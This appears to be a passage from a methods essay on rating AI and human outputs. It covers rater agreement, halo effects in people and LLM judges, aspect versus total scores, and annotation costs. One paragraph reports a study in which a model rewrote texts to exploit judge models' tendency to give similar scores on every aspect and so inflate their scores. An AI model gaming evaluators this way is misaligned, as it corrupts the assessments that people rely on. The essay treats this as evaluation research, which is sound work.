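To save time, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences per answer, which would take about as long as rating the whole answer. Scores based on three sentences had a correlation of more than .8 with scores based on six, but some of that correlation comes from the three sentences being among the six. Even if the scores of an answer's sentences were unrelated, the average of three would correlate about .71 with the average of all six. Agreement between raters is a better argument for the shortcut. With three sentences, the physicians' scores for correctness and risks varied less between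 raters than their whole-answer scores did, although their scores for relevance varied slightly more.

Rating sentences instead of whole answers also changed which answers scored best. When physicians rated whole answers, the human-written ones scored lowest on correctness, at 0.78 against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated sentences, the human answers rose to 0.99 and GPT-4's to 0.98, while Llama's stayed at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues hypothesize that the cause is length bias. The human answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama, and raters may have mistaken elaboration for correctness.

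Another possible explanation is that some short answers leave out something important. A rater judging the whole answer could reasonably call it only partly correct, but a rater who sees one highlighted sentence at a time has no place to record the omission. In that case, the 0.78 would reflect omissions that the 0.99 does not. Researchers could test this by padding the physicians' answers with true but unnecessary sentences. The whole-answer scores should rise if length bias explains the difference, and stay the same if omissions do.

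### Individual criteria and their total

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, a study of automated essay scoring (AES), Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) first measured how much human raters agreed. German university students searched the web and then wrote short texts for four economics tasks and four medicine tasks, producing 631 responses. Two to five trained raters scored each response on a list of mostly yes/no criteria, and the researchers calculated agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) for each criterion.

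In medicine, 32 of 72 alphas were at least tentatively acceptable (in practice, about .67 or higher), compared with only 5 of 31 in economics. These counts include a total score for each task. Without the totals, the counts are 29 of 68 and 3 of 27, and all three acceptable alphas in economics are for the same criterion, whether the student made a serious attempt.

For most of the medicine criteria, raters checked whether the response mentioned something specific, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. In economics, by contrast, they had to decide whether the argument was coherent (alphas from .17 to .36) or whether the student reached a clear conclusion (alphas from .04 to .54). Both economics criteria are yes/no questions, so a yes/no format doesn't guarantee agreement.

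The medical criteria also suggest a way to raise the low agreement about risks in the clinical answers. A "no" on one of these criteria means the answer left something out, and raters often agreed on it because the criterion specified what to look for. Bologna and colleagues propose trying checklists of risks, which would similarly specify which warnings to look for.

Raters agreed more on the total than on most criteria. The total is the average of a response's criterion scores, rescaled from 0 to 1 and excluding the question about a serious attempt. For each task, the table compares the total's alpha with the average alpha of the published criteria, again excluding that question.

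| Task | Criteria | Average alpha of criteria | Alpha of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics: energy-saving nudges | 6 | .31 | .65 |
| Economics: pilots' strike | 5 | .40 | .67 |
| Economics: start-up location | 6 | .38 | .58 |
| Economics: wind park | 6 | .45 | .71 |
| Medicine: breathing | 15 | .63 | .72 |
| Medicine: eye | 11 | .33 | .57 |
| Medicine: circulation | 19 | .61 | .71 |
| Medicine: middle ear | 19 | .58 | .75 |

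In all four economics tasks, raters agreed on the total at least as much as on any of these criteria. In medicine, they agreed more on the most concrete criteria than on the total, with alphas above .9 for several treatments.

Baumartz and colleagues calculated what they call a holistic score by totalling raters' separate judgements, so it summarises a profile. They conclude that raters agree more on a holistic assessment, but no rater gave an overall mark, so the study doesn't show how well these raters would have agreed on an overall impression.

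The alphas also can't be compared with the kappas for the clinical answers. On the pilots' strike task, the raters agreed unanimously on 93 percent of responses when judging whether the student had made a serious attempt. Alpha was only .15 because nearly every student passed, while Randolph's kappa for the same ratings would be about .91.

### Why a total can be more reliable than its parts

The sum of several noisy aspect scores can be fairly reliable because the aspects' true scores are correlated and the errors partly cancel out. Suppose a rater scores four aspects, each with a true-score variance of 1 and an error variance of 1, so that each has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1) = .5. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that the true scores of any two aspects correlate at .6, because good answers tend to be good in several ways.

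The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. Four aspects make six pairs, so the true part of the total has a variance of

4 × 1 + 2 × 6 × 0.6 = 11.2

The independent errors have no covariance and add up to only 4. The reliability of the total is therefore

11.2 / (11.2 + 4) = 11.2 / 15.2 ≈ .74

Both assumptions matter. If the true scores were uncorrelated, their total would have a variance of 4, the same as the errors, and its reliability would be .5, no better than that of one aspect. If the errors also correlated at .6, as a halo effect might cause, their total would have a variance of 11.2 and the reliability would again be .5.

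The same arithmetic gives a low reliability for the shape of a profile, meaning the differences between its aspects. For the difference between two of these aspects, such as how much clearer an answer is than it is correct, the true part has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, because most of what the aspects share cancels out. The error variances still add up to 2, so the reliability of the difference is 0.8 / 2.8, or about .29. Raters can thus agree quite well about which answers are better in total while agreeing poorly about each answer's particular strengths.

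None of this shows that a total is more reliable than an overall mark. If four people each gave an overall mark with a reliability of .5, their average would have a reliability of .80 by the Spearman–Brown formula, slightly higher than the .74 from one person's four aspect scores. The comparison depends on how reliable one person's overall mark is and on whether it's practical for four people to read every answer.

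Raters of short stories showed a similar pattern. For *Art or Artifice* (2023), ten creative-writing experts assessed 48 stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 from language models. Three experts read each story and applied 14 yes/no tests on aspects such as pacing, character and originality. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, ranged from .27 to .66 on the individual tests and averaged .41. The experts' counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at .69.

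That comparison favors the total in two ways. Differences in how strict the raters are lower kappa but don't affect a correlation. The stories also differed greatly in quality, with the *New Yorker* stories passing 85 percent of the tests and those by the best model, an early version of Claude, passing 30 percent. Experts would probably agree less about the totals of stories closer in quality, including stories by today's models.

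### One score for several qualities

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests how well language models use software tools to answer financial questions. Six annotators worked in pairs, and each pair scored one model's work on three measures. Agreement (alpha) was .98 on whether the model used its tools in a logical order and .71 on whether each use was relevant to the question. It was .57 on the quality of the final answer, which annotators rated with a single score covering accuracy, completeness and clarity.

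Cao and colleagues attribute the low figure to differences in how annotators weighed those qualities. If so, asking for three separate scores might have raised it. But the annotators judged the finished answer for one measure and the steps towards it for the others, so what they judged may matter as much as how broad the score was. The samples were also small, with ten examples per model for each measure.

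The researchers add that annotators used the scale differently, and the scores support this. One annotator gave GPT-5.4's answers an average of 3.2 out of 5, and the other gave them 2.4. The researchers also say that the annotators ranked the models in the same order, but the data can't show this because each pair of annotators scored only one model. Comparing scores across pairs doesn't give a consistent order either. The stricter annotator's 2.4 for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models, is lower than the 2.9 that a member of another pair gave Qwen3.5. On the two narrower measures, however, everyone who scored a stronger model gave it a higher average than anyone gave a weaker one.

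This matters whenever an evaluation assigns different raters to different systems. A system can then rank lower because its rater was strict, even if every rater would have preferred it after seeing all the systems.

### Novelty and originality

Experts often disagree about how novel a research idea is. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* collected two or more reviews of each idea, and two later papers measured how far the reviewers agreed on the 98 ideas from its main comparison. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports an alpha of about .25 for novelty. Pairs of reviewers gave the same score on the ten-point scale 20 percent of the time and came within one point 49 percent of the time.

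*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) uses a split-half method. The researchers randomly split each idea's reviews into two groups, averaged the scores within each group, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random splits, the correlation was .26 for novelty and .12 for feasibility. Adjusting for the full number of reviews gives reliabilities of about .42 and .22. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the interval for feasibility includes zero.

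The low reliability of these ratings may partly explain why scores for an idea barely predicted scores for the finished project in the follow-up study. If the novelty ratings have a reliability of .42, even a perfect measure of an idea's true novelty would correlate with them at only about .65, the square root of .42. Noise in the second set of reviews would lower the correlation further. The reviewers may therefore have known more about the ideas' prospects than the near-zero correlations suggest, although noise alone would not reduce a real correlation to zero.

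Raters may agree more when they have something fixed to compare an idea with. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three doctoral students rated 20 ideas. The average correlation between pairs of students was .42 when they judged novelty against a supplied set of papers, but .14 when they judged it against all existing research. For overall quality, the average of four aspect scores, it was .50. With only 20 ideas, these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the pattern in the clinical answers. Raters can compare an idea with the same eight abstracts in the same way, whereas their comparisons with all existing research depend on what each of them has read.

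Raters agreed more on originality in fiction than in research ideas. Kappas in *Art or Artifice* were .40 for originality of thought, .41 for originality of form and .66 for originality of theme. The higher agreement may be due more to the choice of stories than to originality itself, since raters were comparing published fiction with the work of 2023 models, while the research ideas all came from experts or from one strong model.

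### Error or a difference in values?

Two physicians might disagree about whether an answer communicates risks because one of them overlooked a sentence, which is plainly an error. They might also disagree for reasons that are not plainly errors. They might have read the instructions differently or made different guesses about the patient. Or they might both understand the answer perfectly, but one wants every rare side effect listed and the other believes that long lists frighten people away from useful drugs.

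Why raters disagree affects what to do with their scores. More raters will average out random slips, and clearer instructions will reduce misunderstandings. But if half the physicians favor long lists of warnings and half oppose them, the average score represents neither group's view. Reporting the two groups separately would be more informative.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement said whether an AI system's answer met a particular criterion. Even with explicit criteria, the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 77 percent of all judgements were positive, two people guessing at that rate would disagree about 35 percent of the time, which puts kappa at a little under .4.

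Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in judgements, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8 percent as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion.

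Other physicians had already labelled two kinds of uncertainty. When the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the odds were the same as with no uncertainty. Evaluators could therefore reduce some disagreement by writing fuller questions, though this factor explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

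The study offers only weak evidence about values. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more evaluative wording, but wording and text length together explained about 1 percent of the variation. It would be better to have each physician rate the same answers again some weeks later, because a considered view about warnings should persist while slips should mostly disappear. Bologna and colleagues asked their physicians to rate six answers a second time, but six were too few to show anything.

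Separate aspect scores can resolve disagreements about values when raters differ only on which aspects matter more. Two people who agree that an answer is accurate but unclear, but disagree about which matters more, will give it the same aspect scores and different overall scores. Cao and colleagues believe this happened with their final-answer scores, and it may explain some of the disagreement among the lawyers, teachers and executives who graded essays for Diederich and his colleagues. Aspect scores don't resolve the physicians' disagreement about warnings, because the physicians disagree about what a good score on that one aspect means.

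Discussion can raise agreement on a single aspect. For *LitPivot* (2026), two experts from the research team rated ideas on how well they used the relevant literature. Their agreement (alpha) rose from .39 to .80 after three rounds of discussion and changes to the guidelines, which took about 140 minutes in total. The figures don't show whether the experts had cleared up misunderstandings or settled on one person's standard, or whether two new experts with the same guidelines would agree as well.

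### Agreement without accuracy

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. If they scored essays by counting words, their reliability would be close to 1, but the scores would be a poor measure of writing quality. The risk is greater when researchers choose criteria because raters agree on them, since concrete details are easier to agree on than the quality of an argument.

Agreement can also be uninformative. Four of the 29 medical criteria with acceptable alphas had a perfect alpha of 1.00. For three of them, this was apparently because every rater gave every response the same mark, and a criterion marked that way can't help an examiner distinguish between students.

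Baumartz and colleagues point out that a rater who was more accurate than the others would lower the group's agreement. A specialist who spots a dangerous dose that two general physicians missed looks like an outlier in the statistics. To find out who is right, researchers need evidence beyond the ratings, such as a confirmed diagnosis, a program's test results, or the outcome of an experiment testing a research idea.

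## Are aspect scores separate measurements or one impression repeated?

A rater who gives an answer 4 for correctness, 4 for clarity and 4 for completeness may have judged each aspect separately and found the answer equally good on all three. Or the rater may have formed one overall impression and recorded it three times. In that case the profile contains only one measurement, and readers who weight the aspects differently are weighting copies of the same number.

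### Why a high correlation doesn't prove halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports his results for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated .64 with those for character, .58 with those for leadership and .51 with those for physique. The last correlation is the most suspicious, since there is little reason to expect intelligent cadets to have much better physiques than the rest.

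That argument is harder to make about written work. Someone who checks facts carefully probably also organizes paragraphs carefully, so correctness and clarity should correlate even if the rater judges each on its merits. When both aspects have the same reliability,

observed correlation = reliability × true correlation + (1 − reliability) × correlation between errors

where an error is the gap between the rater's score and the true one. With a reliability of .7, very different situations produce an observed correlation of .60:

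| True correlation between aspects | Correlation between the rater's errors |
|---|---|
| .86 | 0 |
| .60 | .60 |
| .43 | 1.00 |

The first row has no halo at all, while in the last the rater makes the same error on both aspects every time.

A second rater can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose two raters independently score the same answers. Each aspect has a reliability of .5, the true scores of any two aspects correlate at .6, and each rater's errors on any two aspects correlate at .5. We should then see these correlations:

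| | Same rater | Different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same aspect | | .50 |
| Different aspects | .55 | .30 |

Each rater's clarity scores match that rater's own correctness scores better than they match the other rater's clarity scores. The two raters' errors are independent, so the .30 can come only from the answers, and the other .25 is halo. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out this kind of comparison in 1959. It may work less well with judge models, because two models with similar training could misjudge an answer in the same way.

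### Estimating halo from what a model can't predict

With a larger panel of raters, researchers can predict every score and then study the errors in the predictions. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which uses the quality of the output, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the aspect. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*, then

log(*P*(*k*) / *P*(*k* − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold(*k*)

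where the threshold is how hard it is to get from score *k* − 1 to score *k*.

As a simplified example in points, suppose a panel gives an essay an average score of 3.5. One rater is usually half a point stricter than the panel. Clarity scores usually run 0.2 points above the average aspect, and correctness scores 0.2 below. We would expect this rater to give the essay 3.2 for clarity and 2.8 for correctness. If the rater gives 4 for both, the differences from the expected scores, called residuals, are +0.8 and +1.2.

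One essay is not enough evidence, but if the rater's residuals for clarity and correctness are positively correlated over hundreds of essays, something other than the essays' agreed quality is moving both scores. The rater's residual halo is the average of this correlation over all pairs of aspects.

However, residual halo can reflect real differences between essays as well as rater error. The model gives each essay a single level of quality, so two aspects that are more closely related to each other than to the rest, such as grammar and spelling, will have correlated residuals even without a halo effect. Residuals will also be correlated when a rater sees merit in an essay that the rest of the panel missed and rightly scores it higher on every aspect.

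### An audit of 12 judge models

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used this method on 12 judge models, including several versions of Claude, Llama and Amazon's Nova. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people scored each essay independently. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data.

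The strictest model scored the Brazilian essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient one, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. If these differences in severity had not been removed before pooling the scores, the aspects would have correlated simply because a strict model marks every aspect down.

The registered comparison set the models' residual halo on the five official aspects of the Brazilian essays against that of the human raters on two sets of English essays. Sunkavalli later had 11 of the models score the same English essays on the same aspects as the human raters, which reversed the result:

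| Essays scored | Judge models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Brazilian essays, humans on English essays | .15 to .49, mean .26 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
| Both on English set 7 | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Both on English set 8 | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

In the first comparison, the models' mean exceeded the combined human figure of .15 by slightly more than the .10 the registered plan required. In the second, no model showed more halo on either set than the worse of the two human raters.

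The human figures rose sharply between the two comparisons, although the raters and their essays were the same. The size of the panel is probably one reason. The Rasch model estimates an essay's quality from the whole panel's scores, so part of each rater's own impression counts as quality and disappears from the residuals. That part was half in the first comparison, which used a panel of two, and only about a thirteenth in the second, which used a panel of 13. If quality is a plain average of the panel's scores, a rater who scores four aspects with errors that correlate at .5 would show a halo of about .27 on a panel of two similar raters and .47 on a panel of 13. The first comparison therefore understated the human raters' halo.

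The second may have favored the models, since they made up 11 of the 13 raters. Anything they all rated highly would largely count as quality and so barely affect their own residuals. A person who disagreed with them would differ from the panel in the same direction on every aspect, which looks like halo. A fairer test would estimate each essay's quality from a separate panel and use that estimate for both people and models.

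Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that the second check might never have happened if the first comparison had come out the other way. The audit therefore provides no good reason to think judge models show a stronger halo effect than trained people, but it doesn't establish that the effect is weaker.

The differences among the models are easier to trust, because one analysis covers all 12 on the same Brazilian essays. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick agreed equally well with the human scores, with a weighted kappa of .38, but residual halo was .38 for Llama 3.3 and .16 for Llama 4 Maverick. Amazon's Nova Lite had a halo of .25, and its successor, Nova 2 Lite, had .49 despite agreeing better with the human scores. A developer who chooses a judge model by its agreement with people could easily pick one whose separate scores add little beyond an overall impression, and upgrading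 the model can reduce or increase the halo.

### Scores that depend on the other aspects in the prompt

If a judge model scored each aspect separately, its clarity score would not depend on where clarity came in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models. The models scored 96 stories on six aspects and 400 news summaries on four, with all the aspects in one prompt. The researchers rotated the aspects so that each appeared equally often in every position.

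An aspect's position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, with one test for each combination of model and aspect. The average gap between an aspect's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the kind of text. The largest gap was 0.80 points.

These shifts show that the scores depend on the prompt, but the shifts aren't necessarily a halo effect. A model might just give lower scores towards the end of any list. To detect a halo effect, researchers would have to check whether a clarity score moves towards the scores the model has already given the same text.

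Adding or removing other aspects can also change a score. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the scores models gave when rating one aspect or checklist item at a time with their scores when rating all of them together. On FLASK, a general test with three aspects per answer, Qwen3-32B gave an aspect the same score both ways only 70 percent of the time, and all three scores matched for 41 percent of answers. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98 percent of the time, so randomness explains little of the disagreement.

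In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a more specific problem they call criteria entanglement, in which a judge model gives similar scores on every aspect even when the text is plainly weaker on some. They had another model rewrite texts to exploit this tendency and counted how often a judge's score rose by at least a set amount. For creative writing, this happened in 19 to 38 percent of cases across five judge models, compared with 4 to 19 percent without the rewriting. For role-play dialogues, it happened in 9 to 28 percent of cases with rewriting and 4 to 15 percent without.

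Li and colleagues think role-play did better because the judge scored each of its aspects independently. That is plausible, but the two tasks also used different scoring systems and thresholds for success. Some of the rewritten texts may also have deserved their higher scores, since the rewriting was meant to preserve meaning, not quality.

### How many things do five scores measure?

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that could produce the correlations among a larger set of scores. In 2024, *Style Outweighs Substance* applied it to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Three factors accounted for 64 percent of the variance in five aspects. The table gives each aspect's loadings, which are its correlations with the factors:

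| Aspect | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .81 | .57 | .10 |
| Completeness | .84 | .36 | −.31 |
| Style | .81 | .33 | −.33 |
| Conciseness | −.10 | −.02 | .60 |
| Safety | .10 | .18 | −.02 |

We can calculate the correlation that these factors imply between two aspects by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. Correctness, completeness and style are closely related, with correlations from .81 to .90. But completeness and conciseness have a correlation of −.28, so GPT-4o's five scores were not just one impression repeated. We would expect this negative correlation if longer answers are more complete.

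Its scores behaved more like three measurements, of general quality, brevity and safety, with some extra information about accuracy. Safety may not count as a separate measurement, however. Safety scores were only weakly related to the other scores, but most systems received nearly identical safety scores, so there was little variation for any factor to explain.

A year later, some of the same researchers studied Arena-Hard again, using four other judge models and the same five aspects (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*). Although they explicitly instructed the judges not to mix the aspects, most pairs of aspects had rank correlations above .93, which they call "factor collapse".

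But part of that correlation must reflect real differences between the systems, which ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that any competent judge would put near the bottom for correctness, completeness and style. Comparing more evenly matched systems would better test whether judges can tell these aspects apart.

Feuer and colleagues also used a standard check on whether two aspects are distinct, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio. The ratio is the average correlation between scores for different aspects divided by the average correlation between scores for the same aspect on different prompts. If these averages are .38 and .40, the ratio is .95, well above the usual limit of .85, and the two aspects are barely distinguishable. The check can't show whether the judge or the answers caused a high ratio, since two aspects that really do always go together would also produce one.

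A single impression doesn't explain everything these judges did. If it did, the aspect scores would predict the overall verdict almost perfectly. They explained 74 percent of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. That model's aspect scores may have been closely related to each other, but its verdicts depended mostly on something other than those scores, or on chance.

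### Does an aspect score add anything to the total?

An aspect score can be useless even if it is free of halo. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a test for school examinations that report a score for each part as well as a total. The test compares how well the part score and the total predict a candidate's true score on that part. If the total predicts it better, there's no point in reporting the part score.

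The part score predicts a share of the variance in the true score equal to its own reliability. For the total, the share is the squared correlation between the total and the true score on the part. In the earlier example of four aspects with independent errors, where any two true scores correlate at .6, the covariance between the true clarity score and the total is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, and the total has a variance of 15.2. The total therefore predicts

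2.8² / 15.2 ≈ .52

of the variance in true clarity, while the clarity score predicts .50. Anyone who wants to know how clear an answer is would do slightly better to ignore its clarity score and look at the total. If the true scores correlated at .4 instead, the total would predict only .38, and the clarity score would be worth reporting.

In a 2010 follow-up, the psychometrician Sandip Sinharay found that part scores must be both reliable and quite distinct from one another to pass. A weighted average of the part score and the total passed more often. An evaluator could likewise combine a noisy clarity score with the total to make it more reliable.

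Halo can make this test give the wrong result, because the test normally assumes that errors on different parts are independent. If the errors in the example correlate at .5, the true figure for the total falls to .37, so the clarity score does better than the total. But an analyst who assumes independence will mistake the shared error for shared quality, calculate .87 for the total, and drop the clarity score. Having two raters avoids this, because the analyst can compare one rater's clarity scores with the other rater's totals.

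### What halo does to totals and differences

As the four-aspect example showed earlier, the difference between two aspects can be much less reliable than either score. When two aspects have equal variances and independent errors,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − observed correlation) / (1 − observed correlation)

If two aspect scores each have a reliability of .7 and their observed correlation is .6, the reliability of the difference between them is (.7 − .6) / (1 − .6) = .25. Each score is mostly signal, but three quarters of the variation in the gap between them is noise, so a one-point gap on a single answer is weak evidence of a real difference. Averaging over hundreds of answers gives a much more dependable profile of a system, unless the rater makes the same error throughout, perhaps from liking the system's tone.

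Halo does its damage to totals by stopping errors from cancelling out. If the errors in the four-aspect example correlate at .5, their combined variance rises from 4 to 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10, and the reliability of the total falls from about .74 to

11.2 / (11.2 + 10) = 11.2 / 21.2 ≈ .53

so the total is hardly more reliable than a single aspect.

A common estimate of reliability moves in the wrong direction. Cronbach's alpha is based on how closely the parts of a total agree:

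alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the parts' variances / variance of the total)

In this example, alpha rises from .63 to .83 as halo lowers the true reliability from .74 to .53. A high alpha across aspects is therefore not evidence that a rater judged them well.

How a halo affects the differences between aspect scores depends on its kind. If a good impression adds the same amount to every aspect, subtracting one score from another removes it. In the four-aspect example, the reliability of a difference rises from .29 with independent errors to .44 when the errors correlate at .5. But a rater may also pull each score towards an overall impression, which shrinks the real gaps. If that halves the gaps and leaves the noise unchanged, the reliability of a difference falls from .29 to .09. Both kinds of halo raise the correlation between aspects, so the correlation doesn't show which kind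 a rater has.

### Scoring one aspect at a time

Asking about each aspect in a separate call is the best-supported way to reduce halo in judge models. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper models on 125 Brazilian essays, each scored on five aspects. Residual halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from .31 to .16.

That result has two possible explanations. The shared part of the residuals may have shrunk, by nearly 60 percent if everything else stayed the same. Or the separate calls may have added independent noise, which would lower the correlation without improving any score. To explain the result alone, that noise would have to make the unshared part about 2.4 times as large. Repeating each call several times and averaging the scores would help to distinguish the two explanations, because averaging reduces noise but would not remove a real improvement. Separate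 evidence is needed to show whether separate calls bring scores closer to human ones.

Separate calls also change how many faults a judge reports. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 known faults. When a judge checked every aspect at once, it never found more than about 15, even when there were more. Checking one aspect at a time removed that limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. Asking about only one kind of fault may make a model more likely to report one that isn't there.

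Scoring each aspect in a separate call does not guarantee separate impressions, since a model can form the same general view of an answer every time it reads it. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of systems on each aspect stayed much the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still makes one call per checklist item by default, specifically to avoid halo.

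People can do something similar by scoring a whole batch for correctness, then shuffling it and scoring it again for clarity, though they may still remember some of the answers. Giving each aspect to a different rater makes the errors independent, but a strict correctness rater and a lenient clarity rater will make every answer look stronger on clarity than on correctness. This doesn't affect comparisons between systems on one aspect, as long as the same rater scores that aspect for all of them.

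A cheaper option is to keep all the aspects in one prompt and average the scores over several random orders. In 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, Xu and colleagues found that using a balanced set of orders brought scores significantly closer to human ratings than repeating one fixed order the same number of times. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Averaging evens out the effects of position, but every prompt still contains all the aspects, so a general impression can still influence the averaged scores.

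Developers can also train the judge to give the same scores in a joint call as it gives in separate ones. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* did this with Qwen3-32B and raised its agreement on FLASK from 70 to 84 percent. The method saves calls, but the judge will also copy any halo or other error in the separate scores.

### Clearer definitions and fewer aspects

Some of the overlap between aspects comes from the rubric. Feuer and colleagues told their judges that correctness includes following any directions about style and formatting, so a badly formatted answer could lose marks for both correctness and style. They also wrote in the definitions of both correctness and conciseness that short answers typically score higher. A judge that followed these instructions faithfully would produce correlated scores.

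*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has stricter rules. Each rubric item must test exactly one thing, and its score must not depend on the other items. A judge may still not follow these rules, as the instruction not to mix aspects showed. Researchers could test how much definitions help by rewriting the overlapping ones, having the same judge rescore the same answers, and checking whether residual halo falls.

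Chen and colleagues point out that every added aspect creates new ways for scores to affect one another. Four aspects make six pairs, and ten make 45. Merging aspects can reduce this interference, and it loses little information when two definitions are nearly the same or when one aspect fails Haberman's test even with independent raters.

A high correlation alone is a poor reason to merge two aspects, though, because the few answers on which they differ may matter most. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that changing one important fact in each of a system's answers lowered its overall score by only 13 percent, while keeping the facts but making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96 percent. An evaluator who merged correctness with style because the two usually rise together could fail to notice when a system starts getting its facts wrong.

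## What does aspect-level annotation cost, and what does the money buy?

A second rater, or a separate pass for each aspect, helps against halo but also costs money. With human raters, the cost of an evaluation is roughly

cost = outputs × raters per output × hours per rating × hourly wage + fixed costs

where the outputs include every system's answer to every prompt. The fixed costs cover writing the rubric, recruiting and training raters, and checking their work.

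Splitting a score into aspects can raise most of these terms. Each rating takes longer, skilled raters charge more, and every aspect needs a definition that raters apply in the same way. The two experts in *LitPivot* spent about 140 minutes agreeing on how to score one aspect. That time is negligible when rating 10,000 outputs, but with only 20 outputs it could exceed the time spent rating.

Software is a small part of the fixed costs. Zouhar and Kocmi asked five researchers to set up a small translation evaluation in five tools. The average time ranged from 11 minutes with Zouhar and Kocmi's own tool to 25 with another, although some researchers failed to get some tools working. Finding raters is harder. *Beyond Prompts* points out that each new language pair needs its own native speakers who also have a strong command of the source language, and that these raters need training and continuing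 checks.

### What experts cost

*Beyond Prompts* also reports unusually complete labor figures. Professional linguists and "assessors" (native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation) applied the RATE protocol to the same English–Russian translations. The table shows how many hours each group would need to rate 10,000 translated segments once. The last column shows how often each group agreed with other experts on which of two translations had the better error-based score.

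| Raters | Hours | Cost | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists, two translations side by side | 3,542 | $48,920 | 75.3% |
| Assessors, two translations side by side | 1,625 | $6,500 | 68.0% |
| Assessors, one translation at a time | 1,717 | $6,865 | 65.0% |

The linguists cost 7.5 times as much as the assessors, because they took 2.2 times as long and earned about 3.5 times as much per hour. Their agreement was seven percentage points higher, but this may overstate the benefit of hiring them, since experts with similar training could share habits that have nothing to do with quality. A judge model cost between $20 and $1,720 for the same volume.

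These are total hours. The linguists' total works out at 21 minutes per translation, over three times the median of 6.3 minutes in RATE's first campaign. The two campaigns used different texts, which may explain part of the gap, but a median also doesn't reflect how long the slowest cases take, so a budget based on medians will probably run out early.

### Better raters or more detailed marks?

Much of the case for expert error marking comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators used MQM to mark and classify errors in ten sets of translations, including some by human translators, for each of two language pairs from WMT's 2020 round. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also gave simple ratings from 0 to 6. The table shows each ranking's Spearman correlation with the MQM ranking, calculated from the published ranks.

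| Raters and method | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own campaign, 0–100 score | .43 | −.05 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 score | .90 | .32 |
| Professional translators, 0–6 score | .99 | 1.00 |

WMT's crowd workers ranked a human translation of the Chinese news last of nine, but the MQM experts ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd ratings could no longer be trusted to evaluate good systems.

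But the last row of the table shows that professionals who gave a single score, without marking any errors, ranked the systems almost exactly as MQM did. So most of the benefit for ranking came from hiring translators. Some of it may have come from extra ratings, because the professionals rated each segment three times and the crowd workers once. WMT's Chinese–English raters also compared each translation with a reference translation rather than with the Chinese original.

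Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still necessary for separating systems of similar quality. They cite two Chinese–English systems that differ by 0.04 points on the 0–6 scale and by 0.29 on MQM. However, MQM scores are more spread out overall. The gap between the two systems is 29 percent of the distance between the best and worst machine systems on the 0–6 scale and 35 percent on MQM, so MQM's advantage is much smaller than the raw differences suggest.

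The marked errors showed how systems differed in accuracy and fluency, which the single score could not. Of the seven machine systems for English–German, the one from Tohoku University and its partners lost the fewest points for accuracy. The eTranslation system lost the fewest for fluency but came fourth for accuracy. A developer might well pay for that information, but an organizer who only needs a ranking could save the money.

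### Marking errors first, then giving a score

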